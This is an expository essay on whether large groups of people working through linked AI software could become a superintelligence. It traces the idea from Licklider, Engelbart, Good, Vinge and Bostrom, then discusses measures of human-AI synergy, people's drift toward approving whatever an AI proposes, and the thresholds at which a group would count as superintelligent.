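# Superintelligence through the integration of people and machines, and how fast it could spread

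## The idea and its origins

Superintelligence through the integration of people and machines is a scenario in which the first intellect far beyond the human level is a large group of people working through capable software that also links them to one another. Most writers on the subject instead expect that intellect to be an independent AI, which reaches its results without people contributing to the thinking.

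Suppose twenty thousand biologists, chemists and doctors set out to cure a family of diseases. Each works through a program that searches the literature, runs simulations, drafts experiments and tracks what every other member has tried. A failed experiment in one laboratory can change the plan in another within minutes, because the software sends the result to the person whose work it affects. She judges it and adds something the program had missed, and the software sends her correction to the rest of the group. No member understands all of the work, and no single program covers it. If such a group could solve problems in nearly any field that no person, existing organisation or independent AI could solve, the group itself could arguably be called a superintelligence, though nobody has built one yet.

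### Bostrom's definition and the five paths

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A program that plays chess better than anyone alive does not qualify, because it is good at only one thing. The definition does not specify what the intellect is made of. Bostrom had deliberately left that open in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which allowed for a digital computer, a set of networked computers or even cultured brain tissue.

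Bostrom did not count groups of people, as they then existed, as superintelligences. He granted that companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but he denied that they are intellects and pointed out that in many fields they do worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Better software might fix such slowness and poor coordination, and by the time of the book Bostrom had a term for a group that overcame them, "collective superintelligence". *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his definition as a system of many lesser intellects whose joint performance across many general domains vastly exceeds that of any present cognitive system.

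The book sets out five paths to superintelligence:

- artificial intelligence, in which engineers build the intellect as software;
- whole brain emulation, in which they scan a brain in fine detail and run the resulting model on a computer;
- the biological enhancement of human brains, from better nutrition to the genetic selection of embryos;
- brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both;
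- networks and organisations, in which many minds become more capable together.

*SRG 4*, part of an online reading group on the book, lists the kinds of improvement Bostrom had in mind for the last of these: better communication channels, aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures, and mechanisms for gathering scattered information. He thought the internet as a whole was a candidate.

The scenario combines two of Bostrom's paths to superintelligence: the fourth, brain-computer interfaces, which link a person to a machine, and the fifth, networks and organizations, which link people to one another. The link to a machine need not be an implant, which Bostrom thought unlikely to produce superintelligence. A screen, a keyboard or a voice channel may carry enough information. Each member works through AI software, so the scenario also draws on the first path, artificial intelligence, but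 it does not require AI that is superintelligent on its own.

Bostrom did not rate this combination highly. *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams with commentary, shows only AI and brain emulation leading to superintelligence in its full form, with networks and organisations helping to speed up those two. Bostrom (2009) gave his reasons in an earlier essay, also titled *Superintelligence*. He urged people to pursue external aids to thought, better scientific institutions and better tools for collaboration, but he expected machines to take the lead in the longer run, because an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one and a copy of a trained machine starts with everything the original knew. Someone who believes in the hybrid scenario can accept all of this and still disagree about what happens before machines take the lead and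 how long that period lasts.

### Symbiosis and augmentation

More than half a century before the book, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote about the same interval in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took the term "symbiosis" from biology. The fig tree depends on one species of insect for pollination, and the insect's larva feeds in the tree's ovary, so neither can do without the other. Licklider wanted an equally close partnership between brains and computers, and he did not count two existing arrangements as symbiosis. Older machines just extended the human arm or eye, while the person supplied all the direction. In the large control systems of the 1950s, engineers had tried to automate everything, and people were left with the jobs that could not be automated.

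In the partnership Licklider proposed, people would set goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations for which no program had a routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, draw graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. Computers of his day could solve only problems that someone had fully formulated beforehand, and Licklider wanted their help with the formulating. He also wanted that help fast enough to keep up with a person's thinking, observing that a commander who had to wait a week for a program to run would get his answer after the battle was over.

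Licklider's evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. When he compared six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, it took several hours to convert their results to a common measure, and then he saw the answer in seconds. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but it does allow a rough estimate. If a machine had done all of the preparatory work instantly, he would have got through his thinking a little under seven times as fast. That is a very large gain for a scientist but nowhere near superintelligence, so freeing individuals from drudgery cannot be the whole mechanism. The estimate also leaves out a change in which problems he would attempt. Licklider noticed that he had been choosing them by whether the clerical work was feasible,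 and better machines would make more of that work feasible.

He also foresaw "thinking centers" within ten or fifteen years, which would merge libraries with computers and be connected by fast communication lines. The benefit he named was that many users would share the cost of large memories, and he did not suggest that the users might make up a single larger intellect.

Licklider conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain in most of its functions eventually, and he treated symbiosis as an interim stage. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The hybrid scenario still depends on a long interim, which would give people and machines time to become something extraordinary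 together.

Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) aimed to increase a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including some that had seemed insoluble. He described an architect who sketches a hillside building on a large screen, has the computer simulate its future occupants' day, and learns that one window will dazzle drivers on the road above between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart proposed to improve a broader system in which the computer was only one part. It consisted of a person together with language, artifacts (physical tools, including computers), methodology, and the training needed to use the other three.

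Engelbart insisted on treating these as one system because a change in any part alters what is worth doing in the rest. He illustrated this with an imaginary typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts with a stylus. Easy copying would let a writer put thoughts down in any order and rearrange them later. She could then keep track of a more complex argument, which would make new working methods practical. He also tried the reverse by tying a pencil to a brick, which made writing slow, large and tiring. He asked what would have become of commerce, government and careful argument in a civilisation that had no lighter pencil. The experiment proves very little, but it is an excellent illustration of how far thought depends on its tools.

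Engelbart used the phrase "intelligence amplification", which he credited to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, to mean raising what people can achieve intellectually without changing their native intelligence. He held that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person, tools, language and method. This scenario takes the same idea further, to hybrid systems in which people and software are coupled so closely that the combination does the important thinking.

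Engelbart also proposed pursuing the quickest gains first, then using the increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He wanted to begin with computer programming because further improvements would depend on that skill. His laboratory later became a test of how far one team can get ahead of others this way.

### The intelligence explosion, with and without people

The best-known account of how gains in intelligence could feed further gains comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, writing in 1965. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the passage at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting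 "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Good's argument does not require a machine. One participant in *SRG 4* replaced the machine with an "ultraintelligent person", since improving people is also an intellectual activity, and asked whether the argument still worked. Another replied that a wasp might far surpass every other wasp in all that wasps do and still be unable to build the simplest computer, let alone a greater intelligence. This reply applies equally to Good's original version, because being much better than one's makers does not guarantee being good enough for the next step. The same condition applies to a hybrid system. It can improve its own software, methods and membership, but the process runs away only if each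 round makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems have become harder.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the integration of people and machines as a rival to AI as a route to superintelligence. In an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he named four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might reach it by themselves. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces might become so intimate that their users could reasonably be considered superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the brain directly. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

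He used "intelligence amplification" for the routes that run through networks and interfaces, and he thought they were very likely much easier than AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on ourselves should be easier than working out what we are and then building machines that are all of that. The argument was good in 1993, but one of its premises no longer holds, because engineers have since trained very capable AI systems on large amounts of data without first working out what human thinking is. It is still true that a hybrid starts with every ability its human members already have.

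Vinge also described the links among people more concretely than his predecessors had. He wanted designers to treat a team on a shared network as a "combination organism", with rules that separated each member's expertise from questions of ego. He proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, to see whether a person could use a program that already beat almost everyone to produce something even better. He thought the use of the worldwide internet as a joint human and machine tool was advancing faster than his other suggestions, and that it might be the first to bring on the singularity, his word for the point at which superhuman intelligence takes over the course of events. He had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was the safer path, but admitted that he had not, because a few greatly amplified individuals could become a sinister elite.

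By 2012 Vinge was treating "computer networks plus humanity" as a separate path from intelligence amplification, and thought it was the path most obviously succeeding. He called the results group minds and proposed to classify them like animals, by size (from two members to the whole human population), speed of response, form of government and how quickly they acquire new members. He also listed their weaknesses, including hijacking, infiltration and misinformation. Vinge's linking of large numbers of people completed the scenario, adding to Licklider's close coupling, Engelbart's view that the whole system does the thinking, and Good's idea of growth that feeds on itself.

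### What the hybrid must compete with

None of these writers had to consider strong AI that could work independently. Licklider's example of machine reasoning was a program that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar mistakes. In late 2026, AI systems working alone can produce new mathematics at research level, write and test substantial software, and work on a technical task for hours. They do nearly everything Licklider assigned to the computer and a growing share of what he reserved for people, including forming hypotheses and checking results. They are less dependable on long, open-ended research, where people still choose the problems, notice when the work has gone wrong, and decide whether the answer is worth having.

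Believers in the hybrid therefore have to show that the partnership would think more effectively than the AI alone. This is harder to show than Licklider's claim that it would think far more effectively than a person alone, which hardly anyone would now dispute. Two participants in *SRG 4* argued about this years ago. One held that a team of humans with better and better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. The other answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but maintained that the team would still be superior, because AI would have serious gaps in several domains that the team would not have.

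That defence is better than it looks, but incomplete. Bostrom's definition requires excellence in virtually all domains, so a system with a few bad gaps fails it however good it is elsewhere, and people could make the difference by filling those gaps. But people filling a gap by themselves only bring performance there up to the human level, and the definition requires performance far above it. In the domains where AI is weak, the group's members and their software would have to work together well enough to do much better than any person.

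Judging whether people and machines could become superintelligent together requires knowing what it takes for people and software to form one system, how to tell that such a system has become superintelligent, and whether human judgement improves a capable AI's results or makes them worse. Even a hybrid that works might come too late, if independent AI closes its remaining gaps before people have learned to combine with it. If the hybrid did come first, its effect on the world would depend on how fast other people could join or copy it, and on whether its first builders could keep their lead in the meantime.

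## What makes people and machines one system

A chemist who looks up a boiling point on her phone is using a tool, and nobody would say she and the phone make up a larger thinker. The twenty thousand researchers in the opening example should count as part of one. Most real arrangements fall between these two cases, so it makes sense to treat integration as a matter of degree.

### Degrees of integration

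Four degrees are enough for most purposes:

- occasional tool use, in which a person consults software when she needs it and could manage without it;
- constant reliance, in which she consults it so routinely that she no longer keeps the information or the skill in her own head, like a driver who cannot cross her own city without satellite navigation;
- joint work with shared memory and feedback, in which the person and the software both draw on a record of what they have tried, and the output of each changes what the other does next;
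- direct neural connection, in which a device exchanges signals with the brain itself.

The order is only rough, because a neural connection can carry much or little information. An implant that transmits a single yes or no integrates a person with a machine less than a research notebook that she and an AI both edit all day. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, replaced the single scale with eight dimensions. They include the direction in which information flows, how reliable and lasting the link is, how much the person trusts the tool, how closely it fits one user, and how much using it changes her abilities. All eight describe the relation between a person and a tool, so a diary can be deeply integrated with its owner even if it is useless to everyone else.

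A more recent classification, in *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), considers what persists from one exchange to the next and divides human-AI combinations into three classes. In an "instrumental" hybrid, such as a person with a robot vacuum cleaner or an old expert system, the person makes all the decisions, and the arrangement can grow only as far as she can supervise it. In a "co-operative" hybrid, a capable AI works alongside her, but only while their goals and behaviour remain compatible. In an "integrated" hybrid, the person and the machine share perception, control and decisions, and the combination has a lasting internal structure. An analyst who asks a chatbot ten unrelated questions cooperates with it ten separate times. They would be much closer to integration if they had built up a record of her methods, past mistakes and open questions, and that record shaped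 how both of them handled the next question.

Tight integration can also do harm. Solé and colleagues call an integrated hybrid "regulated" when the person can still monitor, interpret and constrain what the whole system does. Close coupling then helps because corrections travel quickly, but if the person loses that control, it amplifies errors, dependence or even delusions. One of their examples is a person who becomes over-attached to a chatbot that constantly encourages her, and they stress that this does not require low intelligence. They consider integrated hybrids both the most scalable and the most fragile form.

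Their scheme is a conceptual map, and they place examples on it by judgement. It also deals mainly with pairs, whereas the scenario needs thousands of people who may have conflicting interests. To address such conflicts, they borrow from evolutionary biology the idea that independent units merge into a stable larger individual only where something aligns their incentives and suppresses conflict between them. The twenty thousand researchers would have the same problem. For example, if a chemist loses credit by reporting a failed experiment early, she will report it late, however good the software is.

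### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have long argued about whether a tool can literally become part of someone's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argued that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count as thinking outside it. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. By the figures they cite, players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape in their imagination, but only about 300 to rotate it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If an implant performed the same rotation inside the skull, most people would call it thinking, so by Clark and Chalmers' argument the rotation on the screen should count too.

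Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers claimed that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

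They named three features that make the case convincing: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically trusts what he reads. They were less sure about a fourth, that Otto had consciously accepted the information earlier and that this is why it is in the notebook. They thought the internet would fail these conditions for most people, but that another person could meet them. Their example was a basketball coach whose wife remembered everyone's name for him. If that is right, a mind can extend into a colleague as well as into a notebook.

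In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argued that a connection to a thinker, however close, does not make an object part of the thinking. A pencil does not start to think that 2 + 2 = 4 when a mathematician uses it, and the nerve cells that drive a muscle's contraction are not part of the muscle. Showing that a notebook is part of a mind would require an account of what makes any process mental, and they proposed that a mental process must involve meanings that do not depend on convention. A thought about a tree has such a meaning, whereas ink marks mean something only because people have agreed that they do. Adams and Aizawa admitted that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process mental.

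The logical point holds, because coupling alone doesn't prove that a person and a device form one system. The supporting evidence is now weaker. It was that brains could handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while consumer electronics could not, because brains and devices process information differently. Software can now do both tasks. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument for extended minds makes the error of treating coupling as proof, but they too require more than a tight connection. They think the system as a whole has to take responsibility for the meaning of what it does.

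The hybrid scenario doesn't depend on whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a group might qualify even if every thought in it took place inside either a skull or a computer. Even his refusal to count companies as intellects was based partly on their performance. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, similarly treats a person who exchanges signals with a network of AIs as a working part of it, even if the critics are right that her mind stops at her skull. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, adopt a definition of hybrid intelligence that doesn't refer to the boundaries of minds. It requires people and AI to get better results together than either could separately, and to keep improving by learning from each other.

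### The removal test

Clark and Chalmers pointed out that removing the external part of a coupled system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. Even without the rest of their theory, this suggests a test for any hybrid of people and software. One can measure how far performance falls without the people, then restore them and measure how far it falls without the software.

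Two measures from research on human-AI teams, which *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) reports separately, make the test exact. Let P stand for performance on some set of tasks:

augmentation = P(team) − P(human)

synergy = P(team) − max(P(human), P(AI))

Suppose that doctors alone diagnose 70 cases in 100 correctly, an AI alone diagnoses 85, and the doctors using the AI diagnose 80. Augmentation is 10, because the doctors diagnose 10 more cases correctly with the AI than without it. Synergy is −5, because they still diagnose 5 fewer than the AI alone. In the experiments that *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pools, augmentation is also positive on average and synergy negative.

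Augmentation is the loss in performance from removing the software. The loss from removing the people is P(team) − P(AI). Synergy is the smaller of these two losses, so it is positive only when removing the software and removing the people would each lower performance, as one would expect of a system in which the combination does the important thinking.

In a removal test, the people or machines that remain should have time to reorganise, since almost any team does badly right after losing half its members. Removal also exposes kinds of dependence that have nothing to do with thought. A firm would stop if it lost the one employee with the legal power to sign contracts, even if she never read them. To find out whether she contributes any thinking, the firm could replace her with automatic approval and see whether its results get worse. With a large group, it is also worth cutting the links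 between members while leaving each of them with their own software. If the performance of a group of twenty thousand hardly falls, the group is really twenty thousand separate hybrids, each made up of one person and their software.

### Four cases

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. A mathematician who loses hers can still prove theorems, but she will miss some errors and may have to abandon proofs too long to check by hand. A traditional proof assistant achieves very little without a mathematician. Removing either one reduces what the pair can do, so there is synergy, even though Solé and colleagues would probably class the arrangement as instrumental. The result may change if she connects the assistant to an AI that finds proofs by itself. Removing her may then not lower P if P counts theorems proved, but it may lower P a great deal if P counts theorems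 that other mathematicians want to read, because she was choosing the problems. A figure for synergy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what P measures.

In a firm whose staff direct AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), removing the agents would cut output at once. Removing the staff would take longer to have an effect. The agents might finish an afternoon's tasks just as well, but over several months customers would want different things, one agent's misreading of an instruction would spread into the work of others, and nobody would redirect them. A short trial will therefore understate what the people contribute. Losing one person who acts as a gatekeeper for a network of AIs could also do more damage than losing many other staff. Hemmatian and colleagues draw attention to this role, which was peripheral in research on all-human and all-AI groups but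 becomes central in mixed ones.

When a patient who has lost the ability to speak uses a speech implant, software turns the brain signals from her attempts into words. Neither she nor the software could produce this speech alone, so synergy on the task is about as high as it could be, and the connection is as direct as any that exists. But the implant restores an ordinary human ability and leaves her reasoning as it was. Schneider recounts a thought experiment of Clark's that is closer to what the scenario requires. A woman called Diva can no longer do division after brain damage, so surgeons give her a chip that does it. The chip performs part of her reasoning, but it only restores an ability she had before. A hybrid can therefore pass the removal test perfectly and be no more intelligent than a healthy person.

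The last case is a manager at an insurance company who approves whatever an AI proposes. Suppose she would settle 80 claims in 100 correctly by herself and the AI settles 95. Augmentation, the gain over the person alone, is 15, which the company could easily report as a success. Synergy, the gain over the better of the two, is zero. Approving every proposal automatically would give the same results without her, so the system is an independent AI with a person attached. Yet she meets Clark and Chalmers's three main conditions for the AI to be part of her mind very well, because it is always there, it is easy to consult, and she trusts it completely. That trust is also why she adds nothing to the result. Otto's automatic trust in his notebook is reasonable because he wrote it himself and accepted each entry at the time, whereas the manager never judged the AI's proposals.

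### Why people drift towards approval

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how people end up like this manager. A user can follow any of five strategies. The most demanding is to treat the AI's output as a prompt for her own reasoning and accept a conclusion only after she reconstructs the argument for it. She can also develop ideas with the AI through repeated exchanges, audit its finished work before using it, or check only when the stakes are high. The least demanding strategy is to accept everything unless an error is obvious.

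Her strategy can change after each exchange, according to the rule

s(t+1) = f(s(t), z(t), h(t), ω)

where s is her strategy, h is her history with the system, and ω is the type of user she is, for example one who cares more about quantity than reliability. The signal z has three components: how competent the AI seems, how much error she has noticed, and how much effort it takes to check. Because only noticed errors count, the process can feed on itself. Someone who checks less notices fewer errors, so the AI seems more competent to her and she checks even less. Fluent and confident output makes this worse, since good and bad work look alike until someone examines them. Hila expects users who care mainly about quantity to get stuck in near-total delegation, while those who care about understanding or reliability may settle into selective checking.

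Competition pushes careful people in the same direction. Hila treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Two analysts who both check their work produce reports that people can rely on. If one stops checking, that analyst produces more and gets ahead of the other. If both stop, both do worse than if they had kept checking. Hila also defines an individual's payoff as the quality of the results divided by the effort they took, plus a bonus that grows with the number of people working the same way. If delegation reduces quality by a tenth and halves the effort, the ratio of quality to effort still rises by 80 per cent. Quality may fall further as errors spread and people lose the skill to spot them, but each person still has a reason to keep delegating.

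Some of this drift is sensible. The value of checking a proposal is the chance that it is wrong, times the chance that the person checking catches the error, times the cost of the error. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, the manager catches half of the errors, and each error costs £1,000, then checking is worth £25 per proposal. If a better AI is wrong once in 1,000 proposals, and its errors are so subtle that she catches only a tenth of them, checking is worth ten pence. At that point she is right to approve everything, and the company no longer needs her for this task. A hybrid can therefore turn into an independent AI either because its people have become careless or because they have nothing left to add, and the two cases look the same from outside.

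Hila's model is theoretical and does not establish how many people will drift or how quickly. It also allows for better outcomes, in which a minority of users keep checking, or institutions impose audits and disclosure rules that reward careful work. A group that wanted to remain a hybrid could run the removal test on itself. It could let the AI act without approval on a random sample of low-stakes decisions and compare the results with those of decisions that still required approval. Where approval made no difference, the group could move its people to work where their judgement still affected the results.

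## When a group of people and machines counts as superintelligent

A hybrid that passes the removal test must also think far better than some standard of comparison to count as superintelligent. Writers on the subject disagree about which standard to use and what thinking better means.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of the online reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence improves by gaining members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

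Groups do best on work that can be divided. AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of a smartphone, which a company can design because each part is simple enough for a human to work on. Ten thousand average physicists would probably still have failed to invent general relativity, because someone had to think about gravity, acceleration and geometry together.

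Experiments on small groups fit this picture fairly well. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several, including one from 1938 in which Thorndike found that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. A group can divide up the clues when solving a crossword, but making one is harder to divide because each word restricts the others. In 1952 Taylor and Faust found that groups did better than individuals at a version of twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs.

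When a task doesn't divide, a group can still ask everyone for an idea and keep the best one. Robert Miles, in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video about AI safety, simulated this. He gave each person's ideas an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. On those assumptions the best of 100 ideas has an expected quality of about 150, the best of 1,000 about 165, and the best of eight billion, one from everyone alive, only about 230. (Miles gave lower figures, roughly 125 for 100 people and 135 for 1,000, but the gains shrink in the same way.)

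The model overestimates how well groups perform, because it assumes that people's ideas are independent and that the group can recognise the best one. Miles's counterexample is move 37, played by the program AlphaGo in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. An expert watching thought the move was a mistake, but it more or less won the game. A company of human Go players would have rejected it even if somebody had suggested it.

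Miles assumed that corporations do not use AI, to keep the comparison simple. In the hybrid scenario they do, so they are less limited by their members' ability to recognise good ideas. A proof assistant can confirm a proof that no member would have believed, and a simulation can reject a rocket design before anyone builds it. The limit remains where only people can judge the result, such as whether a line of research deserves ten years of work.

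Speed is harder for a group to achieve. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to deal with one thing. Posting a disk full of data gives high throughput but terrible latency, and large companies are similar. A hybrid that waits for a person's judgement can't respond faster than that person. But *Superintelligence 5* points out that a shop assistant can stop a thief at once because the company has already spent months working out its procedures. Members of a hybrid could likewise agree on a policy in advance and let software apply it in milliseconds. Bostrom complained that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That complaint has less force now, because a program with access to a group's records could answer many questions on its behalf, though questions that required fresh judgement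 would still have to wait.

Bostrom thought the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually do what the others can by building them. A hybrid that excelled only at divisible work might therefore use that ability to develop an AI with quality superintelligence. That AI would replace the hybrid if it no longer benefited from human help.

Adding members may not help much even with divisible work. One participant in the reading group claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blamed poor organisation, including the limited number of papers anyone can read. Another participant, a physicist, thought the easy problems had run out. The first graphene experiments needed little more than a sheet of graphene and a few wires,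 but within years a publishable experiment required several precisely aligned layers with a perfectly clean surface. He also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

The evidence for the claimed decline is weak because it comes from lists of important discoveries, which tend to include a few highlights from each period regardless of how much work was behind them. The disagreement still matters for the hybrid scenario, because software that sends each result to whoever needs it would ease a shortage of attention but do much less about problems that have become harder.

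### Three thresholds

Whether a group of people and machines counts as superintelligent depends on what it must greatly exceed. If the benchmark is any individual, superintelligence has existed since ancient times. If it is any existing organisation, superintelligence may be close, and if it is the whole of humanity as it is today, superintelligence is still remote.

| What the group must greatly exceed | Has anything done so? | What the twenty thousand researchers would have to do |
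|---|---|---|
| Any individual | Many organisations have in particular fields, but none has in virtually all | Beat the best individual even at work that does not divide |
| Any existing organisation | No organisation has, since none can exceed itself | Outperform the largest companies and research fields at nearly everything |
| All of humanity today | Nothing has | Solve problems that everyone else together, using their own AI, could not |

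*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out the most precise version of the organisational threshold. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must also finish perhaps ten times sooner, and meet this standard on virtually all tasks. The paper's four pathways to ASI all start from AGI, but the standard can also apply to a hybrid of people and machines.

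Suppose the comparison group and the hybrid each have twenty thousand experts. In ten years, the comparison group does 200,000 person-years of work. The hybrid has one year, or 20,000 person-years, so even if the work divides perfectly, each member must achieve as much as ten experts did with 2010 technology. Licklider's record of how he spent his time implied a gain of a little under seven times, and that was relative to a scientist with hardly any help from computers. The hybrid's members would need to gain from their links with one another as well as from the software each one uses.

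Genewein and colleagues fixed the comparison group's technology at 2010 because better tools make people more capable, which raises the standard for "better than humans." Without a fixed year, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task.

They also considered calling a system superintelligent when it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. Under the removal test, taking the people away would then barely affect its performance. They rejected this definition partly because it could be much harder to meet, since people might keep improving an AI's results long after it had become superintelligent by the 2010 standard. During that period, both a hybrid and its AI alone could be superintelligent, so the hybrid's success wouldn't show that the AI was not superintelligent, and the AI's success wouldn't show that the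 people had become useless.

The threshold set by all of humanity also rises, because everyone outside the group keeps getting better AI. If the hybrid grew to include most people, hardly anyone would be left to compare it with, and only a comparison with the past would make sense. Bostrom tied his threshold for collective superintelligence to the early twenty-first century, and conceded that by the standards of the Pleistocene, the era of the ice ages, present-day humanity might be approaching superintelligence.

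### Has superintelligence existed for thousands of years?

In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist E. Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, named corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences because they have abilities that people lack on their own. His examples include kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories. Managers could not teach every worker everything about making a car, so they chose the information about the wider process that would be most useful to each. The workers then found ways to improve their own steps. Weyl thinks engineers who treat AI as separate from people make it less useful and more dangerous, because the AI loses the feedback that would keep it stable.

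Others have held similar views. Kuipers (2012) described corporations as intelligent agents that already share the world with us. *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) dates the "true Singularity" to the Industrial Revolution, when markets and bureaucracies became vast systems for processing information. This is much later than Weyl's date of thousands of years ago.

If a superintelligence only has to do some things that no individual can, Weyl is right, and the first group of hunters to kill a mammoth may have qualified. Bostrom's definition also requires breadth, where organisations do worse. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI safety, that organisations are less versatile than human beings. This seems too harsh, because a company can give an unfamiliar task to whichever employee is best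 at it. But as Miles observed, the company then performs the task only about as well as that employee, and a superintelligence would need to perform it far better.

A comment on the AI Impacts article suggests a different test of superintelligence, which is whether people should trust a system's decisions even when they look wrong. When a strong chess program makes a move that looks wrong to an ordinary player, she should assume that she has misunderstood the position. Nobody should trust a corporation in the same way, since share prices often rise when a company dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had long known to be a mistake. Another commenter replied that this kind of superiority is relative, and that a market may be far harder to outguess than any company in it. The test still counts against calling corporations superintelligent in general.

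Weyl might answer that he means something else by intelligence. He cares more about whether a system monitors itself and responds to information by its own internal logic than about whether it completes tasks as a person would. But by that definition a small, well-run club could be intelligent too, so calling a group superintelligent would still require some measure of its performance. His claim is most useful for correcting the idea that thought beyond the individual would be new. A hybrid would extend something people have done throughout history, and would have to do it much better than existing institutions to come close to the organisational threshold.

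Prescott (2013), in *The AI Singularity and Runaway Human Intelligence*, proposed comparing AI with the collective intelligence of humanity and all its tools, which is close to what others have called a global brain. Writers on the singularity tend to compare AI with the unaided brain, which has changed little in about 100,000 years, so AI seems bound to overtake it. But people have used external symbols to store knowledge and reason together since at least the Upper Palaeolithic, and computers are only the latest in a series of aids that includes papyrus, the abacus and the telephone. Humanity's tools include AI, so Prescott argued that any advance in AI is also an advance for humanity, and that AI by itself is unlikely to leave humanity behind.

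Prescott is right about the unaided brain, since nobody judges modern scientists by what they could do without tools. But his conclusion does not follow, because a group that includes AI would keep up with AI even if its people contributed nothing, as the insurance manager does when she approves every proposal. In practice, a group may even do worse than its own AI, since people sometimes overrule good advice. The negative average synergy found in experiments suggests that this is common. Prescott also assumes that people will have access to each advance and control over it. He thought it anthropomorphic to fear that AI would hide its progress and turn on people, but a company or government could also keep an advance from everyone else. Humanity with its technology is a good standard for an independent AI to beat, as long as that technology does not include the AI being tested.

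### Do groups have a general ability?

Superintelligence has to be general. Individuals who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single quantity called *g*. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure an equivalent general ability in groups. They gave 192 groups of three to five people a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources.

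*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* recounts that one factor, known as *c*, accounted for about 43 to 44 per cent of the variation in groups' performance across the tasks. It also predicted how well groups did on new tasks, with a correlation of 0.52 for a game of checkers against a computer and 0.28 for an architectural design task. Squaring these correlations shows that *c* accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in checkers and 8 per cent in design. The correlation between *c* and members' average intelligence was 0.15. Groups scored higher when members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they took more equal turns to speak. Groups with more women also scored higher, which was explained by the women's better reading of emotions.

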